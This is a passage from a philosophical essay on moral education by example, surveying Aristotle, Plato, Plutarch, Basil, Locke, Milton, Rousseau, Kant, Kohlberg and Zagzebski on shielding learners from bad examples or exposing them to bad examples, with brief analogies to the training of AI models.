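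The example shows that this is possible, though courage has no equivalent of "please", a word that is almost always right. For harder cases, Vigani turns to sport. Expert cricket batters can tell a good deal about where the ball will bounce before it leaves the bowler's hand, because they have learned which movements to watch. Baseball players at Duke University train by calling balls and strikes in virtual reality, and the simulation stops earlier in the pitch each time they are right. Vigani thinks moral learners, like these athletes, practise what to notice.

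Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, defends a version of the older view, on which habituation is entirely non-rational and aims at the kind of courage that citizens show when they want honour and fear disgrace. A learner at this stage thinks of "noble" as roughly "what people honour", and teaching later supplies a proper understanding. This gives teaching a substantial role, which some rival readings do not. *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* objects that "non-rational" is a misleading label, because Aristotle describes habituation as a process of acting, and acting may engage all sorts of mental capacities.

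Aristotle's account of courage counts against pure drill. If standing firm is brave on one day and rash on another, a person who has only practised standing firm has not practised courage. Harley may still be right about motives, because a boy can learn to read a situation well while caring mainly about what others will think. But the boy would then depend on the people around him to honour the right things. In a gang that admires theft, his wish for honour would lead him to steal.

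Philosophers still debate learning by doing. *Virtue, habituation, and voluntariness* (2026), a reply to a recent article by Rachana Kamtekar, argues that her account leaves no room for uncharacteristic virtuous acts, such as a timid man's single brave act.

### What exemplars contribute

Aristotle says in the *Poetics*, his work on tragedy and epic, that imitation is natural to humans, who are the most imitative of animals and learn their first lessons by imitating (chapter 4). But a small child may copy anybody, so this tendency doesn't explain why someone would want to be like a good person.

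Emulation comes closer. In the *Rhetoric* (II.11), Aristotle defines it as the pain people feel when others like themselves have good things that they could have too. Emulous people are upset that they lack the good thing and try to earn it, whereas envious people are upset that their neighbour has it and try to take it away. A hero helps a learner in this way only if the learner thinks they could acquire the hero's qualities.

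Emulation can still go wrong. Aristotle's examples of what people emulate include wealth and public office as well as courage and wisdom. In the *Ethics* he lists emulation among the passions, next to anger and pity, and says that nobody deserves praise just for having a passion (II.5). Praise depends on how they feel it and towards what.

The *Ethics* gives the person of practical wisdom a special place as an exemplar. Aristotle defines virtue of character as a settled state that chooses the mean, a middle point between too much and too little, as such a person would determine it (II.6). This middle point varies from one person to another. If ten pounds of food is too much and two too little, a trainer won't simply prescribe six, because six may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. A beginner should therefore copy the trainer's way of judging rather than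 Milo's dinner. No such judgement is needed for acts such as adultery, theft and murder, which Aristotle says are always wrong, whenever and however they are done.

Masi argues that learners can use a wise person as a model and still choose for themselves, provided they think the matter through. But they first have to recognise who is wise, which is hard without being wise themselves. Aristotle relies on families and laws to guide them, so the lawmakers must have good judgement. He ends the *Ethics* by mocking teachers who thought they could make good laws by collecting the ones with the best reputation, as though choosing among them took no intelligence. He says such collections are useful to people who can already judge what is in them, and the same is true of collections of good examples.

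### Shielding with an end date

Although Aristotle relies heavily on practice, in *Politics* he is nearly as strict as Plato about what children see and hear. Book VII, chapter 17 sets out a plan for the early years that starts with plenty of milk and gradual exposure to cold. Until age five, children should have no lessons or work, only play and movement, and nobody should stop them from crying, because it exercises the body. Officials called Directors of Education must check the stories children hear. Both stories and games should mostly imitate the work the children will do as adults. From five to seven, children watch others at the pursuits they will later learn.

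Aristotle would have children live at home until they are seven, and he worries that they will pick up bad ways from what they see and hear there. He wants them to spend as little time as possible with slaves, which reflects the prejudices of a slave-owning society. Above all, he wants the lawmaker to drive out indecent speech, because people who speak lightly of shameful things soon do them. He says the young should never speak or hear it. If a free youth breaks this rule while he is still too young to recline at the citizens' public meals, he should be disgraced and beaten. An older offender should lose his standing.

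Aristotle applies the same reasoning to indecent pictures and plays. He makes an exception for the temples of certain gods whose festivals traditionally involve obscenity, though grown men may worship there on behalf of their wives and children. Young people may not watch comedy or hear iambi (abusive, often obscene verses) until they are old enough to sit at the public tables and drink strong wine. By then, he says, education will have armed them against the harm.

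He supports this with a story about Theodorus, a celebrated tragic actor who never let another actor, even a second-rate one, go on stage before him, because audiences grow fond of the voices they hear first. Aristotle thinks this applies to everything, since "we always like best whatever comes first". He concludes that young people should be kept away from everything bad, especially anything that suggests vice or hatred.

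Aristotle argues that order matters, and that bad comedy does less harm to a man of twenty-one than to a boy of six because the man encountered something better first. Developers who shuffle their training documents at random don't control this order. But the story is weak evidence, because it concerns what theatregoers liked over an afternoon and Aristotle applies it to a whole upbringing.

His theory of habituation gives him a better reason for the end date. A young man who has learned to take pleasure in the right things will be less tempted by the bad behaviour in a comedy. But Aristotle sets the date by age, and he says in the *Ethics* that a person can be immature in character at any age. A badly trained young man would be admitted to the comedy along with the rest. Aristotle calls these remarks hasty and promises to discuss later whether to allow such performances at all, but the surviving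 text of the *Politics* doesn't include that discussion.

### Adults at the theatre

Aristotle disagrees with Plato about adults. Plato feared that people who weep with a hero on stage will find it harder to control themselves at home. In the *Poetics*, Aristotle says that tragedy uses pity and fear to produce a *catharsis* of such emotions (chapter 6). The word can mean purging or cleansing, and scholars have argued for centuries over what he meant. Aristotle gives a partial clue in the last book of the *Politics*, where he describes people in a religious frenzy who grow calm after hearing frenzied sacred music, as if they had received medical treatment. He says that people prone to pity and fear can get similar relief (VIII.7).

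Yet in the same book he comes very near to Plato's fear about the theatre. He says that people who get used to feeling pleasure or pain at imitations are close to feeling the same way about the real thing (VIII.5). He concludes that the young should look at the paintings of Polygnotus, who showed people as better than they are, and not those of Pauson, who showed them as worse.

The two claims are compatible if they concern different people. A child's feelings are still forming, so whatever the child enjoys in a picture or a song becomes part of their character. An adult with settled habits can have a strong feeling at the theatre and go home relieved. Aristotle does not state this explicitly, but he recommends the calming music for adult audiences and keeps it out of the schoolroom. He also does not say how a young man who has never seen a comedy should watch his first one, or whether anyone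 should help him understand it.

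## The case for exposure: from Plutarch's guided reading to Milton's trial by vice

A young man kept away from comedies, as Aristotle advised, will eventually see one. Several writers have argued that people should meet bad examples on purpose. Some want guided exposure, in which a teacher explains the example, judges it or at least keeps watch. Others defend open exposure, in which people meet whatever is out there and judge it for themselves. Both groups think little of sheltered innocence, but open exposure requires much more of the learner.

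### Plato's drinking parties

Plato makes an early argument for guided exposure in the first book of the *Laws*, where an Athenian talks with Clinias, a Cretan, and Megillus, a Spartan. Crete and Sparta put their citizens through pain and fear to make them brave, on the theory that people who have always avoided hardship will run from those who are used to it and become their slaves. Yet both tell citizens to stay away from the greatest pleasures. The Athenian thinks the lawgiver should have reasoned about pleasure in the same way, because citizens with no practice in resisting it will become the slaves of people who can, some of whom are thoroughly vicious.

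In Plato's *Laws*, Megillus is proud that Sparta has no drinking clubs. The Athenian replies that nobody should condemn drinking parties without having seen a well-run one, just as nobody should condemn goats after seeing a few untended ones ruin a field. A well-run party needs a commander who is sober, wise and hard to upset. The Athenian admits he has hardly ever come across such a party.

He then asks his companions to imagine a drug that makes people more terrified with every drink and wears off overnight. Any lawgiver would use it to test and train courage, since it would be much safer than a battle. No such drug exists, but wine has the opposite effect. It fills people with confidence and takes away their shame, so it lets them practise restraint when restraint is hardest. Plato's Athenian recommends it "in the first place to test, and in the second place to train" character. Having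 a drink with a man is also a safer way to find out whether he is lecherous than leaving your wife or children in his care.

The claim about testing is more convincing than the claim about training. The Athenian himself says that a man full of wine loses his memory and good sense and returns to the state of a small child, so it is hard to see what such a man is practising. The best drinker he describes comes to the party trusting in training he already has, and leaves before the last cup because he knows that wine overcomes everyone.

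Plato intends all of this for adults. The second book of the *Laws* forbids wine before eighteen, because it would be pouring fire on fire, and forbids drunkenness before thirty. Men join the convivial gatherings at forty, so they meet vice late, like the good judge in the *Republic*. For a city that will not supervise its drinking, Plato's Athenian proposes stricter limits than Sparta's, with no wine at all for slaves, serving magistrates, or pilots and judges on duty.

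### Plutarch's reading lessons

Plutarch, a Greek biographer and essayist who lived from about 46 to 120 CE, wanted boys to read poetry with guidance. He wrote *Quomodo adolescens poetas audire debeat* ("How the Young Man Should Study Poetry", translated by Frank Cole Babbitt, 1927) for a friend whose son Cleander was growing up alongside Plutarch's son Soclarus. He thought it was perhaps neither possible nor useful to keep boys of their age away from poetry, and that they needed closer supervision when reading than in the street.

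In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen safely. Plutarch doesn't want to plug the ears of boys reading poetry. He wants to tie them to "some upright standard of reason" instead. He also thinks King Lycurgus was foolish to tear up the grapevines because people got drunk, since he could have brought spring water closer and diluted the wine.

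Plato had objected that the young cannot separate a story from the comment on it. Plutarch teaches pupils older than the children Plato had in mind, and he teaches them to do this first. They start with the proverb that poets tell many lies, then learn several ways of handling a bad passage.

- Praise the art and not the deed. People enjoy a good imitation of a squealing pig although they dislike the real noise, and they can admire a painting of Medea killing her children without approving of murder. A wicked speech may be well written because it suits a wicked speaker. Plutarch compares this to the boots of a lame man called Damonidas, which were sorry boots but fitted him.
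- Look for the poet's own verdict. Homer says that Agamemnon sent the priest away "harshly" before he reports the speech. When people complained that Euripides had put the impious Ixion on stage, the playwright is supposed to have answered that he had not taken him off again until he had fastened him to the wheel.
- Set one passage against another. Pindar says in one poem that anything is allowed if it beats an enemy, and in another that unfair pleasures end bitterly. If the poet supplies no reply, the teacher borrows one. Sophocles wrote that only people initiated into the mysteries, a secret religious rite, would fare well after death. The philosopher Diogenes asked whether Pataecion the robber would then do better than the great general Epaminondas.
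- Ask for the reason. As a child, the Roman statesman Cato obeyed his attendant but always wanted to know why. A boy who reads that unsuccessful people must be humble should ask why they must.
- Rewrite the line, if nothing else works. When a character in a play asked what could be shameful if the person doing it did not think so, the philosopher Antisthenes answered with a new line, that a shame is a shame whatever anyone thinks. Babbitt's introduction says that modern readers will find this method "a weak subterfuge".

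Plutarch also wants boys to stop being awed by famous names and to say "wrong" as confidently as "right". He demonstrates with the quarrel that opens the *Iliad*. Achilles is right to call an assembly about the plague and speak to the king as an adviser. He is wrong to swear that nobody, not even Agamemnon, will touch the seer, because this shows contempt for his commander. Starting to draw his sword is worse. He is right again to push it back when Athena tells him to, because he has controlled his anger before doing anything irreparable.

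This exercise weakens the excuse for bad behavior that Plato thought badly behaved heroes gave the young. A boy who has marked Achilles right and wrong four times in one scene no longer assumes that whatever Achilles does is good.

A dispute over Homer's text shows how far Plutarch was from Plato. The ancient scholar Aristarchus cut four lines in which old Phoenix admits he once planned to kill his father. Plutarch says Aristarchus did this out of fear, and defends the lines because Phoenix is warning Achilles what anger can lead to. No known manuscript of Homer contains the lines, according to Babbitt's notes, and editors print them today because Plutarch quoted them.

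The method depends heavily on the guide. Plutarch tells boys not to invent clever excuses for base acts, but he explains away some unflattering lines about Zeus by saying that "Zeus" there means fate. He also points out that Trojans in the *Iliad* beg for their lives and Greeks do not, and concludes that begging is typical of barbarians. Pupils who learned good judgment from him would have learned that prejudice too.

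Plutarch is also more cautious about real temptations than about poems. He admires the Persian king Cyrus for not daring even to look at Pantheia, a beautiful captive. He says that a person who knows his weakness should avoid whatever sets it off, and that only the uneducated throw themselves into the passions where they are least sure of themselves.

### Bad lives and bad flute players

Plutarch gives a separate defence of writing the biographies of bad men in the preface to his *Life of Demetrius*. He argues that practising an art requires knowing the opposite of what it aims at. Doctors study disease to produce health, and musicians study discord to produce harmony. Temperance, justice and wisdom likewise require recognising what is bad and unjust, so Plutarch does not praise people who are proud of knowing nothing about evil, and he calls their innocence foolishness.

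Plutarch takes his examples from two flute teachers. Ismenias of Thebes taught his pupils to tell good playing from bad by letting them hear both and telling them which players to imitate. Antigenidas thought that young men would enjoy good players more if they had also heard bad ones, but this works only on pupils who can already hear the difference. A curator who labels a document as harmful does roughly what Ismenias did, except that a model usually has to predict the bad text, while Ismenias's pupils only had to listen to the bad players.

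Plutarch is uneasy about a third example. At festivals, the Spartans forced their helots, the people they kept in servitude, to drink large amounts of unmixed wine, then brought them into the dining halls to show the young men what drunkenness looked like. Plutarch does not think it humane, or good policy, to corrupt some people to improve others. He instead uses men who have already ruined themselves, pairing the Macedonian king Demetrius with the Roman general Mark Antony.

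The helots were also a poor lesson because young Spartans already despised them, so the sight of a drunken helot may not have prepared anyone for a drunken friend or commander. Plato had relied on the same contempt when he moved lamentation from Achilles to inferior characters. Demetrius and Antony make a harder test because they were generous, warlike and often brilliant. Plutarch says that great natures show great vices as well as great virtues, and he insists that he is not writing about the two men merely to amuse. Yet Monaco, in *Folly and Dark Humor in the Life of Demetrius*, finds the biography full of humour. The humour makes light of Demetrius's vices in the first half and turns to gallows humour in the second. Monaco thinks Plutarch uses it to teach as well as to entertain, but a reader who laughs at Demetrius's vices may also come to like him for them.

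### Basil's bees

In the fourth century, Christian students still learned to read and argue from pagan authors, whose gods committed adultery and fought their own parents. In his *Address to Young Men on the Right Use of Greek Literature* (translated by Frederick Padelford, 1902), the bishop Basil of Caesarea told them to read like bees, which visit only some flowers and take only part of each.

Plutarch had also compared the reader to a bee, but his bee finds the smoothest honey among the roughest thorns, just as a boy can learn something good from a bad passage. Basil uses the comparison to argue for leaving such passages alone. When poets portray base conduct, he says, students should run away and stop their ears, because familiarity with evil writings prepares the way for evil deeds. He claims that Odysseus stopped his ears too, although in Homer only the crew had wax in theirs.

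So Basil exposes his students to a rival culture much more than to vice, and he filters that culture first. He leaves out the love affairs of Zeus but keeps the story of Pericles, who let a man insult him all day and then lit the man's way home in the dark. Basil thinks that students who know such stories will no longer find Christian commands about enemies impossible to follow. Where pagan and Christian teaching differ, he expects the comparison to strengthen their regard for the better one, much as Antigenidas expected young people to enjoy good flute players more after hearing bad ones.

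Basil also puts the weaker material first. In his view, young people are not ready for the depths of Scripture, so they practise on pagan books, as people get used to the sun's reflection in water before looking at the sun. He can reverse Aristotle's best-first order only because he has already removed most of what worried Aristotle, and because his students know what they are reading for.

### Locke's warning

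John Locke's *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), a book of advice on raising a gentleman's son, proposes a milder kind of exposure. Locke preferred a tutor at home to a school, because boys at school learn vices from one another. But he wanted the tutor to describe the world to the boy gradually, before the boy entered it. The boy should hear which people will flatter him, which will try to mislead him, and what they hide behind good manners.

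Locke had noticed that shielding can also fail by making a pupil distrust his teachers, a problem that has little to do with weak resistance. A young man who has heard nothing about vice leaves home and finds that the world is not as his tutor led him to expect. His new companions tell him that the old rules were only for children, and that grown men do as they like. He sees fashionable people doing this, so he believes his companions. He stops trusting his teachers because they kept silent, and he may reject their good advice along with the rest.

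Describing vice to students is less risky than having them encounter it, because they don't have to drink or keep bad company. But Locke ranked knowledge of the world below virtue, which he thought was harder to acquire and very hard for a young man to recover once lost. Psychologists have since tested a related idea called inoculation.

### Milton's trial

The English poet John Milton went further than any of these writers. In 1643 Parliament required an official licenser to approve every book before it was printed, and Milton attacked the order the following year in *Areopagitica*. Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech* summarises one of his precedents, Dionysius of Alexandria, a third-century churchman who was commanded to read every book that came his way and judge for himself.

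Milton argues first that avoiding vice is no achievement for someone who has never faced it. "I cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue", he writes, and he compares such virtue to a runner who slinks out of the race. He says the true Christian can consider vice with all its attractions and still prefer what is better. He believes that people are born impure and that trial purifies them.

Milton next argues that people have known good by way of evil since Adam ate the apple. Good and evil grow up together in this world, he says, and look so alike that telling them apart is like Psyche's task in the myth of separating a huge heap of mixed seeds. He also argues that choosing well requires being able to choose badly. God gave Adam reason, and reason is simply choosing, so an Adam who could not have sinned would have been a puppet.

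Finally, Milton denies that removing books removes sin. He argues that a greedy man who loses all his treasure still has his greed, and that young people locked up under the strictest discipline of a hermitage will not become chaste unless they were chaste when they arrived. A state that wanted to protect morals by licensing books would also have to license songs, dances and balconies, and twenty licensers could not inspect every lute, violin and guitar. Plato had been willing to regulate nearly all of this, but Milton thinks the project is hopeless because the list is so long.

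Milton is also confident that Truth, left to grapple with Falsehood, will not lose "in a free and open encounter." But many people have seen it lose, unless "free and open" means that everyone has the time and skill to judge. Milton partly concedes this when he allows that children and "childish men" lack the art of turning dangerous books into medicine. He says others may urge them to abstain, though he doubts that force could make them. His model of temperance is Guyon, a knight in Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*. In Milton's description, Guyon walks with his palmer, a pilgrim who acts as his guide, through scenes of wealth and pleasure so that he can see them and yet abstain. Cambridge University Library adds that the freedoms Milton wanted were limited, and that he refused to tolerate Catholicism.

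### Building virtue or revealing it

Milton says that trial purifies people, but his remark about the hermitage suggests that it only reveals their character. If the strictest discipline cannot make anyone chaste who did not arrive there chaste, character seems to be fairly settled before temptation comes. His own example of a free choice is not encouraging either, since Adam had reason and a clear warning and ate the fruit anyway.

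Milton's example of the greedy man doesn't prove enough. Taking away the man's treasure does not cure his greed, but neither does leaving it with him. If Aristotle is right that people become unjust by doing unjust things, keeping temptation out of reach at least stops them from practising injustice. And even if nobody deserves praise for a virtue they have never had to use, an untested person may still go on to behave well.

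Plato's drinking parties raise a similar problem. Suppose ten men drink together and four behave well. Those four may have had more self-control before they started drinking, so their behaviour doesn't show that wine trains it. To find out whether the party trained anyone, the lawgiver would have to see whether the other six did better the next time. They have some reason to improve, because the Athenian's lawgiver exhorts people during the trial, honours those who do well and disgraces those who do not. Without that correction, a man who behaves shamefully at every party is getting practice at being shameless.

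Of the methods in this section, Plutarch's seems the most likely to train a pupil. His pupils judge one passage after another and hear whether they judged well, which is how people learn most skills. It is less clear that learning to judge Achilles' anger helps a boy control his own. Plato's theatregoers knew that the weeping hero was behaving badly and still enjoyed weeping with him. Plutarch sees that judgement alone is not enough, and wants the boy to feel enthusiasm for noble deeds and disgust at mean ones. But his only means of producing these feelings is the teacher's praise and blame, which a boy will care about only if he already respects the teacher.

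None of the guided schemes starts with an unformed learner. Plato's drinkers are middle-aged, Basil's students know what they are reading for, and even Soclarus and Cleander have attentive fathers and years of upbringing before they come to the poets. Plutarch did not think that upbringing was all good. He complained that boys reach philosophy full of what they have heard from their mothers, nurses, fathers and tutors, who all worship the rich and shudder at death, and he wanted the poets, properly read, to begin undoing that influence.

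## The case against relying on examples: Rousseau, Kant and the reply from exemplarism

Plato, Aristotle and Plutarch disagreed about which examples young people should meet, and when, but they all expected well-chosen examples to do some good. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant were more doubtful. Rousseau thought that children take the wrong lessons from good stories, and Kant thought that no example can teach anyone what goodness is.

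### Rousseau's slow start

Rousseau's *Emile; Or, On Education* (1762) follows an imaginary boy whom a private tutor brings up in the country. Rousseau wants the boy's education to be "purely negative" for the first twelve years or so. The tutor keeps vice out of the boy's heart and error out of his mind, but doesn't yet teach him virtue or truth, because small children cannot reason about right and wrong and would absorb bad ideas before they could question them. Plato would have agreed with this reasoning, but he replaced the bad stories with better ones, while Rousseau wants to avoid giving the boy any substitute for as long as he can.

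Rousseau imagines an adult trying to explain morality to a small child. The adult says that something is wrong, and the child asks what "wrong" means. The adult answers that it means forbidden, and that people who do forbidden things get punished. From this the child learns only to avoid getting caught, and proposes to do it in secret and lie if anyone asks. The adult says that lying is wrong, the child asks why, and the conversation starts over.

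Rousseau thinks training in good habits often goes the same way. Adults teach generosity by having children give away coins, which mean so little to them that a child would sooner give away a hundred coins than one cake. Locke had suggested arranging things so that the most generous child always ends up with the most. Rousseau calls this the generosity of a moneylender, who gives an egg to get a cow, and he expects it to stop when the rewards stop. Aristotle could reply that such a child has been practising greed all along, since habituation is supposed to train what people enjoy as well as what they do. Rousseau calls copied virtues "the virtues of a monkey", but admits that children too young to feel the point of good actions must copy them until they understand.

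Rousseau prefers lessons that come from events. In one, Emile plants beans and waters them every day, then finds them all dug up. He is furious at the injustice until the gardener explains that Emile had planted them on top of his rare melons. The tutor offers the gardener half the crop if Emile can have a corner of the garden. The gardener lets the boy have it for nothing, but warns that he will dig up the beans if anyone touches his melons. Emile learns about property from losing his beans, without hearing about an honest man he should resemble.

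This takes enormous control. Rousseau says that a tutor cannot be master of the child without being master of everything around the child, including the neighbours. He asks where such a child could live, suggests the moon or a desert island, and admits that the difficulties may be insurmountable. When the child does see a bad example, such as a man in a rage, Rousseau tells the tutor not to lecture. If the boy asks about it, the tutor should say that the poor man is ill and has a fever.

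### The fox, the crow and the medicine

French children of Rousseau's time learned the fables of the seventeenth-century poet La Fontaine by heart. In one, a crow sits in a tree with a cheese in his beak. A fox praises his looks and says he would be the phoenix of the woods if his voice matched his feathers. The crow opens his beak to sing and drops the cheese. The fox takes it and remarks that flatterers live off the people who listen to them.

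Rousseau goes through the poem line by line as a child might hear it. The word order is strange, and the child has no idea what a phoenix is. The fox says "without lying", so the child learns that people lie, and the tutor has to explain that the fox only says this because he is lying. Some of Rousseau's complaints are pedantic, such as that the poet doesn't specify the cheese, but his objection to the moral is serious. The fable is supposed to warn children against flattery. Rousseau says that they laugh at the crow and love the fox, so they learn how to get a cheese out of somebody else's mouth.

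He finds the same pattern in other fables. When the ant refuses to feed the starving grasshopper, children side with the ant and learn to mock people while turning them away. They identify with the lion when he keeps all the spoils, and with the gnat when it defeats the lion. Rousseau thinks children take the winning part because nobody likes humiliation. There are exceptions, such as a little girl he remembers who was told the fable of the well-fed dog and the starving wolf to teach her obedience, and who wept because she was not a wolf.

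Plato worried about gods and heroes who behave badly, because their standing excuses what they do. The fox has no such standing and appeals to children because he wins, so a censor looking for misbehaving heroes would miss him.

Children can also misunderstand stories that contain only good conduct, as an anecdote from Rousseau illustrates. Alexander the Great, when he was ill, received a letter warning him that his doctor, Philip, meant to poison him. He handed Philip the letter and drank the medicine. Rousseau once heard a boy, who had learned this story from his tutor, tell it beautifully at dinner. The adults at the table disagreed about what it showed, and some thought Alexander merely rash. Rousseau thought Alexander had staked his life on his belief in virtue. Afterwards he took the boy for a walk and asked what was so brave about it. The boy admired Alexander for swallowing a nasty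 drink in one gulp without making a face. He had been made to take medicine himself two weeks earlier and could still taste it.

So an adult can choose the words that reach a child, but what the child learns from them also depends on things the adult never thought about. Warnick had similar doubts about Telemachos, but Rousseau's boy is a better illustration because he missed the point without being misled or drawn to anything bad. Rousseau offers only anecdotes, and he partly invents the child's reactions to the crow. Psychologists have since run experiments on what children take from stories.

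### Books, when they come

At twelve, Emile hardly knows what a book is. His first is *Robinson Crusoe*, and for a long time he has no other. Rousseau likes it because Crusoe, alone on his island, has to judge everything by its use and has nobody to impress. Emile may imagine he is Crusoe, but he should also look for things Crusoe forgot or could have done better.

Emile doesn't study history until his late teens. Rousseau wants historians who report facts and keep their opinions to themselves, and he loves Plutarch for the small details that show what a great man was like at home. But if Emile ever wishes to be someone else, even Socrates or Cato, Rousseau says that he, as tutor, has "failed entirely". This is hard to reconcile with encouraging the younger Emile to imagine himself as Crusoe. Perhaps a boy of twelve can do that without thinking less of himself, while a young man who wants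 to be Cato is ashamed of who he is.

The fables also return once a flatterer has deceived Emile, because he will then see at once that the crow was a fool. Rousseau would cut La Fontaine's closing morals. He thinks they take away the pleasure of working out the point and tie the lesson too closely to one case, and that a pupil who can't understand a fable without the explanation won't understand it with one. Plutarch, who supplied a comment for every bad passage, would have disagreed. If Rousseau is right, explaining a bad example mainly helps learners who hardly need the explanation.

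### Kant: judging the example first

Kant admired Rousseau, but his own objection to examples would apply even if children understood stories perfectly. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that nobody could give morality worse advice than to derive it from examples (4:408, by volume and page of the standard German edition). He argues that before we can use someone as a model, we must judge whether they deserve to be one, using a principle we did not get from them. He applies this even to Jesus, whom people must compare with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as holy.

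Kant also argues that an example doesn't show the person's motive, which matters most. On his view, an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is their duty. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may do so out of duty or just to keep customers coming back, and an observer can't tell which. People can't even be sure of their own motives, since self-interest, which Kant calls "the dear self", may lie behind the noblest sacrifice (4:407). The number of good examples doesn't matter either, because Kant thinks everyone owes their friends honesty even if there has never yet been an honest friend (4:408).

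Kant still thinks examples can encourage people. They show that what the moral law commands can be done, and they make a general rule easy to picture (4:409). This is in some tension with his argument, just before, that no one can point to a single certain case of acting from duty. He may mean that examples prove only that the conduct is possible, whatever the motive was.

Kant thinks good conduct can move people strongly if teachers don't spoil its effect. A correspondent had asked him why moral teaching achieves so little, and he answers that teachers weaken it by adding every motive they can find in an attempt to strengthen it. He says that if they simply described an upright act, done under great temptation and with no hope of reward in this world or the next, even fairly young children would feel its force and wish they could act that way (4:411, note). In his lectures on education,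 Kant warns that a child who is rewarded for being good will do right only for the reward. When the child goes out into the world and finds that good conduct often goes unrewarded, he will do right or wrong, whichever suits him.

Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), turns this into a teaching method. Teachers should search old and new biographies for cases and have pupils judge them, since even young people bored by theory enjoy arguing about whether someone really acted well. In his main case, powerful people want an honest man to join them in slandering an innocent woman, such as Anne Boleyn. He refuses their gifts. Then his friends threaten to drop him, the king threatens his life, and his own family begs him to give in. Kant expects a boy of ten to go from approval to admiration, and finally to a lively wish to be such a man. The case is instructive because each new threat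 removes another selfish reason the man could have had for refusing.

Kant is much less keen on stories of extraordinary merit. He thinks that stories of noble deeds that go beyond duty make young people long for a greatness they will never reach and regard ordinary obligations as petty. A boy who dreams of dying for his country may not bother to repay a debt. Kant also dislikes using other children as models. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that a teacher should not tell a naughty pupil to be like the good boy, because the pupil will only hate the good boy for making him look bad.

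### Kohlberg and the bag of virtues

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made a similar complaint about moral education in twentieth-century schools. He asked children about dilemmas, the best known of which is whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he can't afford. Kohlberg was more interested in the children's reasons than in whether they said yes or no, and he sorted those reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment up to principles that a person would apply to everyone.

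Schools usually taught traits such as honesty and loyalty through praise and example, which Kohlberg dismissed as teaching a "bag of virtues". People can put whatever traits they like on the list. The names also hide disagreements, since what one person calls integrity another calls stubbornness. And the list gives little help with a dilemma like Heinz's, because a pupil who has learned to admire both honesty and compassion still has to decide what to do when they conflict.

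Boyd argues in *The Character of Moral Development* that Kohlberg's sixth stage implies a positive picture of what a good person is like, although readers have often assumed that Kohlberg left no room for character. After some years of working in schools, Kohlberg also softened his position, writing in 1978 that teachers have to teach particular values and behaviour as well as lead discussions. Discussion alone can fall short because a pupil can give an excellent argument about the Heinz dilemma and still cheat in a test.

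### Zagzebski's reply: admiration comes first

Kant's argument assumes that people need a standard before they can recognise a good person. Linda Zagzebski denies this in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010). She thinks that people pick out exemplars directly, by admiring them, and that moral concepts such as virtue and duty come afterwards.

Zagzebski borrows the idea from a theory of language that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1970s. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O. They had no definition, but they could point to a river and mean "liquid like that". In *Virtue Theory and Exemplars*, Zagzebski says that exemplars are "persons like that", and that we find out what makes them good by studying them, much as chemists found out what water is.

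Zagzebski works this out in detail in her book *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). According to Birondo's (2017) review, she defines a virtue as a deep and lasting acquired trait that we admire on reflection, and a duty as an act that people with practical wisdom would see as the only option and would feel guilty about not doing. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), she also intends the theory to be useful in moral education, because admiration motivates people. A child who admires someone already partly wants to be like them, so the teacher doesn't have to supply the motive separately.

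Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, puts Kant's question to Zagzebski again. If we can identify exemplars only because we already understand moral concepts, those concepts can't rest on admiration. Zagzebski's comparison with water partly answers this, since people can recognise things they cannot define. But early users of the word "water" must sometimes have pointed to some other clear liquid, and chemistry could eventually correct them. It is less clear what would correct someone who admires the wrong person.

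Zagzebski answers that we can trust our admiration if it survives reflection over time, as we compare it with everything else we think and feel. Birondo agrees in general, but shows how unsettled the results can be. Zagzebski's example of a hero is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life to hide Jews from the Nazis in the sewers for months. But Socha first helped because they paid him, and he hoped that it would make up for his past sins. When the survivors came out, he proudly told bystanders, "These are my Jews." Birondo also asks about kamikaze pilots and the 9/11 attackers, whose admirers thought them brave. Reflection may not settle such cases if everyone a person knows admires the same thing, and Birondo says the theory had better not leave the answer to "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll".

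A worse case came up after the book appeared. Zagzebski's example of a saint was Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, the year after his death, L'Arche published an inquiry's finding that he had drawn at least six women into manipulative sexual relationships. Many thoughtful people had admired Vanier for decades, and their admiration had survived plenty of reflection because they didn't know about his conduct. Zagzebski can say that the method worked in the end, since they withdrew their admiration once they found out. Kant could reply that they withdrew it because they already knew that such conduct is wrong, whoever does it. I think Kant has the stronger argument, at least about how people find out that an exemplar is a bad one.

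Other critics doubt that the theory helps teachers much. Wilson and Watson, in *Review Essay*, argue that exemplarism struggles to account for mistaken admiration and to offer practical guidance on moral development. *Rethinking emulation* argues more specifically that a theory of moral growth should explain, step by step, how an infant becomes a mature person with practical wisdom, and that Zagzebski's account of admiration falls short of this.

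### A learner raised only on good examples

Suppose a girl has grown up hearing only stories about honest and loyal people. Her best friend steals some chocolate and asks her to tell the shopkeeper that they were both at the park. The stories praise honesty and loyalty equally, so they don't show her which to choose.

Rousseau would want to know what she enjoyed in the stories. If she liked the applause that heroes receive, she will do whatever wins applause from the people around her, which here means her friend. Kant would expect her to behave well as long as life resembles the stories, and to go wrong in this case. He calls innocence splendid but says that it "is easily seduced" (4:405), and a friend she admires could easily talk her round. She would do better if she had practised asking whether everyone could act on the rule she is about to follow. Kohlberg would listen to her reasons,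 because she might tell the truth only from fear of the shopkeeper.

Zagzebski's theory gives more reason for hope about the girl. She can think of the wisest person she admires and ask what that person would do, and her wish to be like them gives her a reason to do it. This works only if she has met wise people in the stories as well as honest and loyal ones, and if she admires the wise ones more than she admires her friend.

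It may also depend on her knowing some bad people. Zagzebski is reluctant to name anyone contemptible apart from Hitler, which Birondo finds bewildering because contempt is central to her theory. He thinks a strong sense of what is contemptible protects people from false heroes, and this girl has had no chance to develop that sense.

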